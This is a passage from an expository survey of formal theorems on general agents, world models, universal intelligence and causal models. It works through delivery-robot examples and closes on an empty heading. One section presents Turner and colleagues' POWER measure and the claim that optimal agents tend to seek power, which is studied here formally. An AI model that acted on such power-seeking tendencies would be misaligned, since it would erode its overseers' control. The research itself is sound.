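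With runs of up to n, the error for a deterministic agent shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n in Theorem 1. For agents that are not optimal, Cifuentes's proof needs goals about three times as deep and again requires δ below 1/2, though he thinks the technique probably works for any δ. For an optimal agent, the error is at most 2 log(n + 1)/n, which at P = 0.2 drops below the limit from Theorem 1 only after about 1,300 attempts. In practice the error is much smaller than this limit. With n = 20 the limit is 0.30, but the range found above is only 0.044 wide.

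The larger gain is that the agent has to be competent on far fewer goals. The number of composite goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially, roughly as 2^(2^(n|S||A|)), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With the width limited to two, it grows singly exponentially, as 2^(2n|S||A|). For the delivery robot at depth 3, which is enough for a single attempt at the door, this limit reduces the number of goals from a number with more than 10¹⁷ digits to about 10³⁶.

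Nobody could test an agent on 10³⁶ goals either, but the proof uses only about n questions per transition, each short enough to write down.

### Agents that cannot see where they are

Cifuentes's third extension covers partially observable environments, in which the agent's observations may not identify the state. The delivery robot might have a room sensor that sometimes fails, or all four rooms might look the same to it. The goals still refer to the actual rooms. The theorem for randomising agents also holds here, with the same limit on the error. So even an optimal robot that can never tell which room it is in must encode how often the office door sticks.

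The proof is simple. Suppose the robot makes its opening bet and then picks every action at random, ignoring its sensor. Because every room can be reached from every other, the robot will eventually try the office door from the corridor as many times as the goal requires. Each attempt succeeds with the usual probability. The goals have no deadline, so the robot wins each bet exactly as often as the best robot with perfect sight would. Only its choice of bet matters, and to make that choice it needs to know the probability that an attempt succeeds.

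Randomness also helps a robot without memory reach ordinary goals. Suppose the mail room and the corridor look alike, going east leads from the mail room to the corridor, and going north leads from the corridor to the office. A robot that always responds to the same observation in the same way never reaches the office, because it always goes east or always goes north. One that picks its direction at random gets there with probability 1. Cifuentes gives a similar, abstract example to explain why he dealt with random policies before hidden states.

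He has doubts about what the result means. The test goals hardly depend on the environment, apart from the one probability they test, and an agent that moves at random can be optimal at them. The agent does all its reasoning in the first step, when it works out which of two events is more likely.

The agent can also achieve a goal without knowing it, because the goal refers to states it can't observe. Cifuentes notes that phrasing goals in terms of observations would avoid this oddity, but the theorem would then fail. If every room gives the same observation, the robot's choices have no effect on what it observes, so the optimal policy is the same whatever the door's probability. It is an open question which transitions one could recover from an agent with goals of this kind. Goyal and Yadav consider predicting observations instead of hidden states. They show that, in environments that can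 be reset, an agent optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that makes these predictions. Their method repeatedly recreates the same history to query the agent again. It also works when the resets are only approximate, with a small, bounded error and exponentially fewer samples.

Finally, Cifuentes suspects that a time penalty could make the theorem false. Wandering is optimal only because the robot isn't penalized for delay. With a penalty, the best score would depend on how quickly the robot can get back to the corridor, and therefore on the rest of the building, whereas the proof relies on the best score depending only on the door.

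### Competence at one transition

Another way to weaken the demands on the agent is to stop requiring it to be competent everywhere. In *World Models in Pieces*, Yikai Lu and colleagues begin by arguing that no imperfect agent could meet that requirement for goals of every depth. Suppose a robot's success rate on some goal is 90 per cent of the best possible. If a longer goal requires it to succeed at that task 22 times in a row, returning to the start each time, its relative success rate drops to 0.9 to the power 22, or about 0.1, which is a shortfall of about 90 per cent. With enough repetitions, the shortfall will exceed any permitted failure rate below 1.

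The argument is less damaging to Theorem 1 than it seems. Richens and colleagues fix a maximum depth, so their definition doesn't require success at unlimited repetitions. The proof also assumes that the robot handles each repetition as it would the goal on its own. But a goal-conditioned policy may treat the longer goal differently, and could be optimal at it despite being poor at the short one.

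Lu and colleagues instead study each transition separately, with its own set of goals. A goal belongs to a transition's set if its best achievable probability depends only on the probability of that transition. The bets on the office door qualify, because a competent robot is certain to get back to the corridor. A goal of getting through the office door and then a second unreliable door would not qualify.

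In their questions, the robot chooses between exactly r successes in n attempts and exactly r + 1. An optimal robot prefers r + 1 when the door's probability of opening is above (r + 1)/(n + 1), so its answers place that probability in one of n + 1 equal intervals. With ten attempts at the rehung door, which opens with probability 0.3, the robot prefers exactly three successes (probability 0.267) to exactly two (0.233) or four (0.200). The door's probability of opening must therefore lie between 3/11 and 4/11, and the estimate is the midpoint, 0.32.

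For δ below 1/2, the theorem of Lu and colleagues limits the error to

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

The first term shrinks as 1/n, but the second stays the same however many attempts the goal includes. For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the second term is 0.026. This limit is tighter than the one from Theorem 1 up to about 300 attempts and looser after that. Lu and colleagues claim an advantage only for small δ and moderate n.

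The second term arises because neighbouring numbers of successes become almost equally likely as n grows, so a robot with a positive failure rate may choose either one over a wide range of r. With 1,000 attempts, P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, it may switch anywhere from r = 278 to r = 322. Given the original bets on few and many, the same robot would have to switch at 299, 300 or 301. The new theorem is therefore better on short goals because it avoids the loose inequality in the proof of Theorem 1, rather than because its questions reveal more.

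Its method also has a different purpose, which Lu and colleagues describe as auditing where an agent is reliable and where one can safely build longer tasks on its abilities. The method cannot discover how an unknown environment works, because before certifying a transition the algorithm checks the robot's answers against the true probability, which someone has to supply from a simulator, logged data or direct measurement. The algorithm also examines only the robot's first action, so a robot that picked the right bet every time and then stayed in a corner would receive the certificate without ever completing a goal.

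To test the method, they trained ten agents on 4,000 random steps each, in environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and tried to certify 100 transitions. These are the shares that passed:

| Allowed failure rate δ | n = 25 | n = 100 | n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.0% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.05 | 35.7% | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| 0.10 | 46.0% | 29.2% | 24.7% |
| 0.15 | 53.5% | 40.2% | 35.0% |

At n = 100 and δ = 0.01, the certified transitions had a mean error of only about 0.003. But luck can account for most of this pattern. Each agent planned with probabilities estimated from its own training data, and 4,000 steps give about 40 observations of each state-action pair. For an outcome with probability 0.2, an estimate from 40 observations is typically off by 0.06. It falls in the same interval as the true value about 24 per cent of the time with 26 intervals and about 6 per cent with 101,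 close to the 26.0 and 7.3 per cent in the first row. The filter found the transitions that each agent happened to have estimated well. That is useful, but it is weak evidence that agents specialise in the parts of the world they need.

In a second test, Lu and colleagues used a maze with 625 cells. They placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. Their results from a setting based on Atari games are harder to reconcile with the theorem. At δ = 0.01 and n = 100, the theorem limits the error of any certified transition to 0.008, yet the reported mean error is 0.053. Either the setting violates the theorem's assumptions or the reported error measures something else.

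### Occasional lapses across a range of tasks

A generally competent person still fails completely at some tasks. *What capable agents must know*, a post about world models and consciousness, lists average performance, random policies and hidden states among the extensions that a realistic theorem needs. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) moves towards average performance by letting the agent miss its performance bound on some tasks.

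They study robots whose actions are ready-made skills, such as "pick up the orange block". A state affords an action if taking it there has roughly the result the agent intends. A state where the gripper is next to the block affords picking it up, but a state where the gripper is across the room doesn't, because the gripper would close on air. Some affordances are robust across a range of tasks. For example, a robot can usually grasp a block with nothing on top of it, whether its job is to build a tower or to clear the table.

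Khetarpal and colleagues measure failure on each task by the regret in its probability of success, not by the fractional shortfall. They require only that, for any task up to a certain depth, the regret exceeds ζ with probability at most q. The agent's policy then determines a partial world model, which gives transition probabilities only for the state-action pairs in the agent's affordances. The model may be inaccurate or missing for other pairs.

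The proof uses the original bets on few and many, but some of the answers may be wrong. A robot might bet on many for every k up to 14 and on few from 15 onwards, apart from isolated mistakes. Khetarpal and colleagues find the single switching point that disagrees with the fewest answers. Isolated mistakes hardly move this point, because shifting it far would take a stretch of mostly wrong answers. With 100 attempts, ζ = 0.1 and q = 0.05, their theorem implies a less than 3 per cent chance that the error exceeds about 0.11.

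This relies heavily on errors being independent across tasks, which is doubtful for neighbouring questions about the same door. A robot that wrongly believes the door opens half the time will answer incorrectly at every k between the true switching point and its own, and the procedure will return the robot's mistaken belief as its estimate. Such a robot could still do well on nearly all other tasks. The bets make up a tiny share of all tasks, so an agent could fail every one of them with almost no effect on its average. The requirement therefore has to hold for each test question, not just on average.

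Khetarpal and colleagues also tested how useful partial models are for planning. They used a language model to predict the results of a simulated robot's actions in block-moving tasks, and in one version they let it consider only actions it had first judged workable. With three blocks, planning with the full model found no reward within its budget of four simulations, while the restricted version needed an average of 2.75 simulations to find one. The restricted version made slightly more calls to the language model, 43 against 40. These results, averaged over four runs, support the practical case for ignoring actions that cannot work. They don't test the theorem, because the researchers supplied the model instead of extracting it from a competent agent's choices.

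### What "general" still means

Weakening a theorem's assumptions makes the theorem stronger. If an agent needs a world model to do well on a small set of goals, it also needs one to do well on any larger set that includes them. Cifuentes strengthens the conclusion of Richens and colleagues in this sense, but his formal condition is still so demanding that a robot that met it would deserve to be called general. The condition covers every ordered sequence of subgoals up to the given depth and every choice between two of them.

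But the proof uses very few of these goals, and an agent could be good at those few without being good at much else. For example, a delivery robot could know every transition probability in the building, use this knowledge to choose its opening action in each bet, and move at random from then on. It would be optimal on all the test goals. But if it were asked to be in the corridor on the next step and in the office on the one after, it would have a 1/5 chance of picking the right action at each step. It would succeed with probability 0.032, which is 96 per cent lower than the best robot's 0.8. It would also take about 24 steps on average to get from the mail room to the office, compared with 2.25 for a robot that goes straight there.

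The test goals therefore require knowledge of probabilities but little skill in acting on it. Competence at these goals is not itself a sign of general ability, which includes choosing well between uncertain options, as the maintenance robot example showed.

Lu and colleagues move furthest from the ordinary meaning of "general". They treat a general agent as a specialist that handles some subset of goals well, which fits real systems better than assuming uniform competence. However, without a requirement on the size or variety of the subset, a robot that can only open one door would also count as general.

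The wandering robot also shows that we can't measure an agent's generality by extracting a model from it and checking the model's accuracy. The robot has a perfect model of the building but cannot reliably follow a two-step instruction.

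## Averaging reward over many environments or many reward functions

The temporal logic definitions require a low failure rate on every goal, or nearly every goal. An older approach averages the agent's reward over many tasks, so high reward on some tasks can make up for low reward on others.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed averaging reward over every environment that a computer could simulate. They condensed experts' informal definitions of intelligence into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turned this into a formula that applies to any machine.

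### Universal intelligence

In their setting, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Both may respond at random and both may use the whole history. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

- E is the set of environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
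- V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that the agent π collects in the environment μ.
- K(μ) is the description length of μ, also called its Kolmogorov complexity. It is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies μ on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit of description halves it.

Legg and Hutter limit the total reward instead of using a discount factor, because any discount factor makes the agent short-sighted on some scale. With γ at 0.95, for example, rewards more than about 20 steps away count for much less, and some tasks need longer plans.

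The weights are necessary because E is infinite, so its environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the environments with the most weight.

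An agent can therefore lose reward in a particular environment by acting sensibly. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a questioner points to twenty banknotes in turn and asks "Yes or no?". Answering "yes" wins the note in every round except the thirteenth, when it gets the player shot. An intelligent player learns to say "yes" and dies, while a less intelligent player who misses the pattern might survive by luck. But the intelligent player does better on average across all the games that begin in the same way.

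Complexity is also different from difficulty. An environment can have an intricate structure and still be easy because it gives full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity alone, because Occam's razor concerns the simplicity of a hypothesis about the world, not of a good strategy.

The formula represents goals only through the rewards in each environment and has no separate symbol for them. If an agent is rewarded for visiting the office in one case and the charging room in another, the same building counts as two different environments. A single sum therefore covers both task generalisation and domain generalisation, and the total score doesn't show which of them an agent is good at.

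Nobody tells the agent its goal, either. It has to work it out from the rewards, as a dog does when a trainer gives it treats. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this mixes two abilities, working out what the task is and carrying it out. A robot that could satisfy any temporal-logic formula it was given, but ignored rewards, could score low.

### Two agents in three environments

Suppose E contains only three environments. Each lasts ten steps, and at each step the agent presses a left or right button. Each correct press gives a reward of 0.1.

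- **Left:** pressing left is always correct.
- **Change:** a press is correct if it differs from the previous one. The first press never pays.
- **Code:** the correct presses follow the fixed sequence R R R L L R L R R R.

We compare two agents. The learner starts with left, repeats a press that paid and switches after one that didn't. The memoriser plays the code in every environment, whatever happens. If the shortest programs for the environments have 2, 3 and 10 bits, the scores are as follows:

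| Environment | Bits | Weight | Learner's reward | Memoriser's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 1/4 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Change | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Code | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.313 | 0.126 |

The memoriser is perfect at Code, but this adds only about 0.001 to its score. Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a simple learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Deep Blue can only play chess, which takes many bits to describe.

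AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, uses the weights 2^(−K(μ)) as its initial probabilities for which environment it is in. It updates these probabilities as it observes and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. By construction, it has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it.

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) considers an agent that picks one member of a group at random at the start and acts as that member throughout. Its expected reward in each environment is the average of the members' expected rewards. Because the score is a weighted sum of these rewards, the agent's score is also the average of the members' scores. For example, an agent that tosses a coin to act as the learner or the memoriser scores about 0.22, which is worse than the learner. A worst-case measure can instead rank the mixture above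 every member. If one robot can only deliver and another can only recharge, each has a success rate of 0 on its worst errand, while an agent that tosses a coin to act as one or the other has a success rate of 0.5 on both errands.

### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

Description length depends on the reference machine, because a task that takes one short command in one programming language may take a page in another. Any program for the first machine also runs on the second if we put a translator in front of it, so no description grows by more than the length of the translator. But each extra bit halves the weight, so a difference of ten bits changes it by a factor of about 1,000.

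Suppose we replace the reference machine with one that reads the first bit of each program, runs Code if that bit is 1, and otherwise runs the rest of the program as the old machine would. The description of Code shrinks from 10 bits to 1, while the descriptions of Left and Change grow by one bit each. The weights become 1/8 for Left, 1/16 for Change and 1/2 for Code. The learner now scores 0.41 and the memoriser 0.56, so their ranking has reversed although neither agent has changed.

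Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how extreme the effect can be, using a slightly different version of the measure with discounted rewards and a somewhat larger set of environments.

One of their examples uses a single environment, where the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. A valid set of weights can give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total and share the rest among all the others. An agent then scores above 0.999 if it always starts with the right action, and below 0.001 if it always starts with the wrong one. If we choose the environment so that AIXI's first action leads to hell, AIXI scores among the least intelligent agents, provided that it still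 uses the original weights for its own beliefs.

A second construction gives AIXI what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. If AIXI's prior assigns this environment a high enough probability, AIXI follows the policy, unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never discovers that deviating wouldn't be punished, because everything it observes while following the policy fits this environment as well as the normal ones.

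AIXI with a dogmatic prior can therefore score close to the minimum under ordinary weights. The chosen policy scores close to the maximum under the dogmatic weights. So any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores as almost perfectly intelligent under some choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

### Natural machines, other weights and finite tests

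One reply is that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and Legg and Hutter had expected rankings to be stable only among simple or natural machines. The theorems don't refute that expectation, but they show that it needs a separate argument, because universality alone does not guarantee stable rankings.

The argument would need a criterion for which machines are natural, and attempts to find one have failed so far. Markus Müller tried to base one on how easily machines can simulate one another. He imagined moving at random from machine to machine, with short translators more likely than long ones, and hoped to weight each machine by the long-run share of time spent on it. Leike and Hutter report that this process has no stable distribution.

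They also consider accepting only machines with short translators to and from a trusted machine. This limits how much bias one can build in, but someone has to choose the trusted machine. It also gives less protection against machines that favour simple policies. The translator for a dogmatic machine has to contain the favoured policy, but a policy such as doing nothing takes very few bits to describe, so the translator can still be short.

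Another reply is to change the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Anyone who gives up Occam's razor still needs other weights, because comparisons without weights are empty or impossible to satisfy. For example, Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and strictly better in at least one, because for any two policies that differ in their results, there is an environment that rewards one and punishes the other.

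A worst-case rule doesn't work either. For every environment in which left leads to heaven and right to hell, there is another with the two swapped, and no agent can have a success rate above one half in both. Richens and colleagues can use a worst-case rule because they fix the environment and assume that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes such traps.

Some weights are harder than others to manipulate in favour of a particular agent. Leike and Hutter mention a proposal by Shane Legg and Joel Veness to use symmetric weights, under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly 1/2. One way to get this symmetry is to pair each environment with another of equal weight that rewards wrong presses instead of right ones. The memoriser then averages 0.5 in every pair, since it does as badly in the second environment as it does well in the first. The learner averages 0.95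 for Left, 0.75 for Change and 0.55 for Code, so it outscores the memoriser on any machine that gives both environments in each pair equal weight.

However, symmetry only prevents rigging in favour of agents that ignore rewards. A cleverer memoriser could use its first reward to find out whether it is in Code or the twin, and then play the code or its opposite accordingly. It would average 0.95 over the pair, so it would again rank above the learner under any machine that gives the pair enough weight.

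The third reply is to give up the infinite sum and test agents on a finite sample. Legg and Hutter sketch a test that generates programs at random, runs the agent in the environment each program describes, and combines the scores. If we toss a coin for each bit of a program, short programs come up in proportion to their weight, so we can take a plain average of the scores. With 10,000 environments, the sampling error is typically no more than 0.005. Legg and Hutter also suggest going through the programs in order of length. In that case the tester must reset the agent's memory between environments, or the agent could learn the order and cheat.

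Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on turning the definition into a practical test. They note that this is not straightforward, because a computer can only approach the exact value in the limit. Sampling makes a measurement possible, but the result still depends on the choice of machine, which is now the choice of a programming language for the random programs. Everyone can at least see that choice and vary it. If two agents rank in the same order across several ordinary languages, that is evidence about the agents, though no theorem guarantees that the order will hold.

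### POWER: what a position allows

One can also average over reward functions while keeping the environment fixed, which is closer to measuring how many goals an agent can achieve in one place. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses such an average to define power, understood as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The paper examines the claim that intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals were.

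In their setting, a reward function R assigns a number to each state, and D is a probability distribution over reward functions. V\*(s, R) is the optimal value of the state s, meaning the highest expected discounted return that any policy can achieve from s when the reward function is R. The simplest measure of power would be the average of V\* over D, but it has two defects. It includes the reward for the starting state, over which the agent has no control, and it usually grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues therefore define

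POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over D of [V\*(s, R) − R(s)].

The subtraction removes the reward for the starting state, and the factor in front turns a discounted sum into an average reward per step.

A robot moves around a small building with a corridor, an office and a storeroom whose door locks behind the robot. In the corridor, it can wait or enter either room. In the office, it can wait or return to the corridor. It can never leave the storeroom. All moves succeed, and γ is 0.9. Suppose first that each room's reward is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

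In the storeroom, the robot receives the same random reward forever, which averages 0.5. From the corridor, an ideal robot goes to the room with the highest reward and stays there, and the highest of three such numbers averages 0.75. An ideal robot in the office has the same three options but needs an extra step to get to the storeroom, so its average is slightly lower, about 0.74. The table also shows what happens if only one room pays, with a reward of 1 per step:

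| Starting room | Random rewards | Only the corridor pays | Only the office pays | Only the storeroom pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Office | 0.74 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Storeroom | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

POWER thus depends on the reward distribution. With random rewards, the office has more POWER than the storeroom, but if only the storeroom gives reward, being locked inside it is better than being in the office. Turner and colleagues point out that even a state the agent can never leave can have the maximum POWER under a suitable distribution.

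Turner and colleagues avoid choosing one distribution by asking what holds for most distributions. In the example, the office scores higher than the storeroom in two of the three cases where a single room gives reward, because the robot can get from the office to any room that might give reward. More generally, Turner and colleagues prove that if the options in one state include a copy of the options in another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most ways of assigning the rewards to states. The result only orders the states and doesn't give a number for each.

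POWER doesn't measure an agent's skill, because its formula uses the optimal value, which is the value of the best possible policy, and not the agent's actual policy. An expert robot and a broken one at the same position in the corridor both have a POWER of 0.75. Turner and colleagues mostly study optimal policies, though they relax the assumption of optimality in an appendix.

To measure skill, we can replace the optimal value with the value the agent achieves when given the reward function R. Under the random rewards above, any robot that ignores R averages 0.5, because each room's reward averages 0.5. Only a robot that adapts its behaviour to R can do better. For example, a robot that goes to the office when the office has the highest reward, and otherwise waits in the corridor, averages 0.625. It achieves half of the possible gain over a robot that ignores R.

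The robot's mean regret over the reward distribution is the difference between POWER, 0.75, and the robot's own average, 0.625. In the storeroom, every robot has a regret of 0, because no choice it makes there affects its reward. We therefore learn little about an agent from an average over reward functions unless its starting position gives it real choices. Researchers can measure this kind of average in practice by training a single agent on many reward functions.

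### How rarely a random policy does as well

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, names two main limitations of Legg and Hutter's measure. The measure depends on the reference machine, and it assumes that the agent's utility is a reward the agent observes. But many agents value things they can't observe directly. For example, a person may care how many people have malaria without receiving a signal that tracks the number.

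Kosoy's alternative starts from a trajectory utility U and a prior over environments, and asks how hard it is to do as well as the agent by chance. In its simplest form, the score of a policy π is

g(π, U) = −log₂ (the probability that a random policy has an expected utility at least as high as π's).

The score is in bits. The policy π scores 10 bits if one in 1,024 random policies does at least as well. Rescaling the utility function doesn't change which policies do at least as well as π, so scores can be compared across goals with different reward scales.

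The score depends on how we draw the random policy. Suppose we draw ten button presses by tossing a fair coin. Only one sequence in 1,024 gets everything right in Code, so the memoriser scores 10 bits. The learner gets half of the presses right, which 62 per cent of random sequences match or beat, so it scores only 0.7 bits. But in Left, the learner also scores 10 bits, just for pressing the same button ten times. Kosoy instead weights policies by simplicity, as if someone wrote their programs at random. "Always press left" has a very short program and comes up often, so matching it earns few bits.

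The score also requires a utility function, and we may not know what an agent is trying to do. We can't just choose the function on which the agent scores best, because for any policy we can invent a utility function that rewards exactly what the policy does, which would make every agent look perfect. Kosoy's Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM) addresses this by penalizing utility functions with long descriptions. For each utility function and prior, it takes the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the agent and subtracts the length of the description of the utility function and prior. It then picks the utility function and prior for which this difference is largest.

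The memoriser shows how the penalty for complex goals works. A policy that gets everything right in Code needs about 10 bits to specify the sequence, and so does a utility function that rewards the sequence. The difference is about zero, so perfect performance on this invented goal does not make the memoriser an agent. A high score requires a goal that is much simpler to state than any policy that achieves it equally well.

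ADAM depends far less on the reference machine than the Legg–Hutter measure does. Changing the machine changes an agent's ADAM score by at most a fixed number of bits, and scores have no upper limit, since AIXI's is infinite and computable policies can exceed any finite score. A similar guarantee would be useless for Legg–Hutter scores, which lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee is still weak for simple agents. If two agents' scores differ by 5 bits and changing the machine can shift each score by 50, their order still depends on an arbitrary choice of machine.

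Program length also doesn't reflect computing time. A short program that searches every possible continuation to the end would play perfect chess, even if each move took longer than the age of the universe. The measure subtracts the length of the rules, and the program needs little beyond them, so perfect chess scores few bits. Kosoy regards ADAM as tentative and expects to replace its measure of complexity with one suited to agents with limited computing resources.

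Neither version measures generality on its own. ADAM is based on the single goal that best explains an agent's behaviour, so an agent that excels at only one goal can score highly. We can average the simpler score over many goals, but we again have to choose weights. The simpler score is also hard to estimate for capable agents. At 40 bits, we would have to draw about a trillion random policies to expect one that did as well.

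## Theorems stated with utilities: changed environments, bets and value predictions

In their temporal-logic theorem, Richens and colleagues derive a world model from an agent's success at many goals in one fixed environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) had already proved a counterpart in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, where the agent has a single utility function and the environment changes. They asked whether an agent that copes with many changes has to know what causes what or can rely on other regularities in its training data.

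### One utility function in many changed environments

Each morning, the delivery robot either takes a parcel to the office or leaves it in the mail room. On some mornings the office door is jammed, and on some the office is damp, but the robot can't check either before it decides. A delivered parcel is worth 1, a parcel left in the mail room 0.7, and a trip to a jammed door 0. Past records show how often each combination occurs:

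| | Door jammed | Door free |
|---|---|---|
| Office damp | 28% | 12% |
| Office dry | 12% | 48% |

The door jams on 40 per cent of mornings, so going to the office has an expected utility of 0.6, and the robot should leave the parcel in the mail room.

The caretaker now installs a dehumidifier that keeps the office dry. If damp makes the door swell, the door will jam on only 20 per cent of mornings. Going is then worth 0.8, and the robot should go. If instead a jammed door keeps fresh air out and makes the office damp, the dehumidifier won't change how often the door jams, and the robot should still leave the parcel. The records fit both explanations equally well, so the robot can't tell from them alone whether to go.

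Richens and Everitt describe the environment by a causal Bayesian network, a graph with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. A change to the environment is an intervention on the network, such as holding the office dry. They consider local interventions, which alter a variable without regard to the values of the others, for example by fixing it or reversing it, and mixtures, which select an intervention at random. Local interventions can be defined whichever way the arrows point, so describing one to the agent does not reveal the arrows' directions.

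The agent learns which intervention has occurred and must then choose with a regret of at most δ. Adapting to an unknown change is harder than adapting to a known one, so it requires at least the same knowledge.

The theorem assumes, first, that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility. The robot meets this condition, since its choice does not affect whether the office is damp or the door is jammed. Prediction and classification tasks usually meet it too, but most control problems do not. The second assumption is that the best decision depends on the probabilities, because if one decision were always best, the agent could make it without knowing them.

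For almost all such tasks, the optimal decisions after every mixture of local interventions determine the whole causal network over the variables that influence utility, directly or through other variables. If the agent has small positive regret, its decisions determine an approximate network, with an error that grows in proportion to δ. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes only how widely another one varies. The average utility of every decision could then stay the same, so no decision would reveal the variable's effect.

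### Finding the point where the agent changes its mind

Suppose we want to know p, the probability that the door jams when the office is kept dry. We tell the robot that the caretaker will dry the office with probability q and otherwise nail the door shut. Leaving the parcel is worth 0.7 either way, and going is worth q × (1 − p). The robot goes at q = 1 and leaves the parcel at q = 0, so it switches somewhere in between. An optimal robot switches where the two options are worth the same, which is where q × (1 − p) = 0.7. If we observe the switch at q = 0.875, then 1 − p = 0.8 and p = 0.2.

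If the caretaker keeps the office damp, the robot prefers to leave the parcel, so the alternative must favour going, such as taking the door off its hinges. The robot now switches at q = 0.43, which gives p = 0.7. The door therefore jams more often in a damp office than in a dry one, so damp must be a cause of jams. If jams caused damp instead, p would be 0.4 in both cases.

We can also work out how often the office is damp from the robot's decisions, even though the robot never observes the damp and its utility doesn't include it. When the caretaker leaves the damp alone, the same method gives a jam rate of 40 per cent. The jam rate is 70 per cent when the office is damp and 20 per cent when it is dry, so the office must be damp on 40 per cent of mornings.

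A robot with a regret of up to 0.02 may switch anywhere from q = 0.85 to q = 0.90 in the dry office, so the estimate of p lies between 0.18 and 0.22. Weak causes can be missed because of this imprecision. If damp raised the jam rate only from 38 to 41 per cent, the robot might make the same decisions as if damp had no effect, and the recovered graph could omit the arrow. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated tasks, each with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, and showed that it can recover causal networks from decisions alone.

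The method resembles the bets on the office door, with the probability q in place of the threshold k. But the questioner needs more information, including the agent's utility function and a list of the relevant variables with any common causes. Richens and Everitt hope that one could extract causal models from AI systems that control things people don't yet understand, such as fusion plasmas. Their proof supports this only where people can already name the variables and describe interventions on them to the system.

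The theorem also requires low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every variable, including mixtures few agents will ever face, such as a caretaker choosing at random between a dehumidifier and a hammer. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes has learned part of the causal network, but they have not proved how large a part.

Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions after any of these interventions, for any utility function that depends on the same variables. If training on one objective in many environments forces an agent to learn such a model, the agent has the information it needs for objectives it never trained on. They suggest this could explain how narrow training objectives produce broad competence, though an agent may have the information without using it.

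Their result also implies that no training method can guarantee low regret after every change if the training data don't settle the direction of cause and effect. More records like those above would never settle it. The robot could find out if the caretaker planed the door so that it never jammed, and the robot then saw how often the office was damp. If damp fell from 40 to 20 per cent of mornings, jams were causing it, and if it stayed at 40, they were not.

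### Why a changed environment demands more than a new goal

Richens and colleagues combine the two theorems to argue that domain generalisation requires strictly more knowledge than task generalisation. Suppose damp and jams are now part of the state the robot sees. The transition function gives the probability of each combination of damp and jams the next morning, given today's combination and the robot's action. With these probabilities, an ideal planner can find an optimal policy for any goal.

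Two buildings can have the same transition probabilities even if damp causes jams on the same morning in one and jams cause damp in the other. The same policy is then optimal for every goal in both buildings, so we can't tell from even perfect performance on every goal which building the robot is in. But the robot needs to know this once the caretaker installs a dehumidifier. Knowing the causal relation between two variables at the same moment is therefore necessary for domain generalisation but not for task generalisation.

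Domain generalisation requires *strictly* more than task generalisation only if it also requires everything that task generalisation does. The theorem of Richens and Everitt recovers only variables that influence the agent's one utility function. A robot that values only office deliveries could adapt perfectly to every change without knowing about a faulty socket in the charging room, but a robot with many goals would need to know about it. The claim therefore holds only if every part of the state influences the utility function. It also needs a version of the theorem for tasks in which the agent's actions change the state. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, credit Ceriscioli and Mohan with such an extension in 2025.

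The transition function contains some causal knowledge, since it gives the effects of the agent's own actions. Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question: what we can expect when we observe something, what happens if we intervene, and what would have happened had we acted differently (counterfactuals). Aran Nayebi shows in *What capable agents must know* that exact transition probabilities are enough to answer questions about interventions on the agent's actions, but generally not counterfactual questions. Suppose pushing and pulling each open a door half the time. The transition probabilities are the same whether pulling would have worked every time pushing failed or would have failed every time too.

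### Bets scored by average regret

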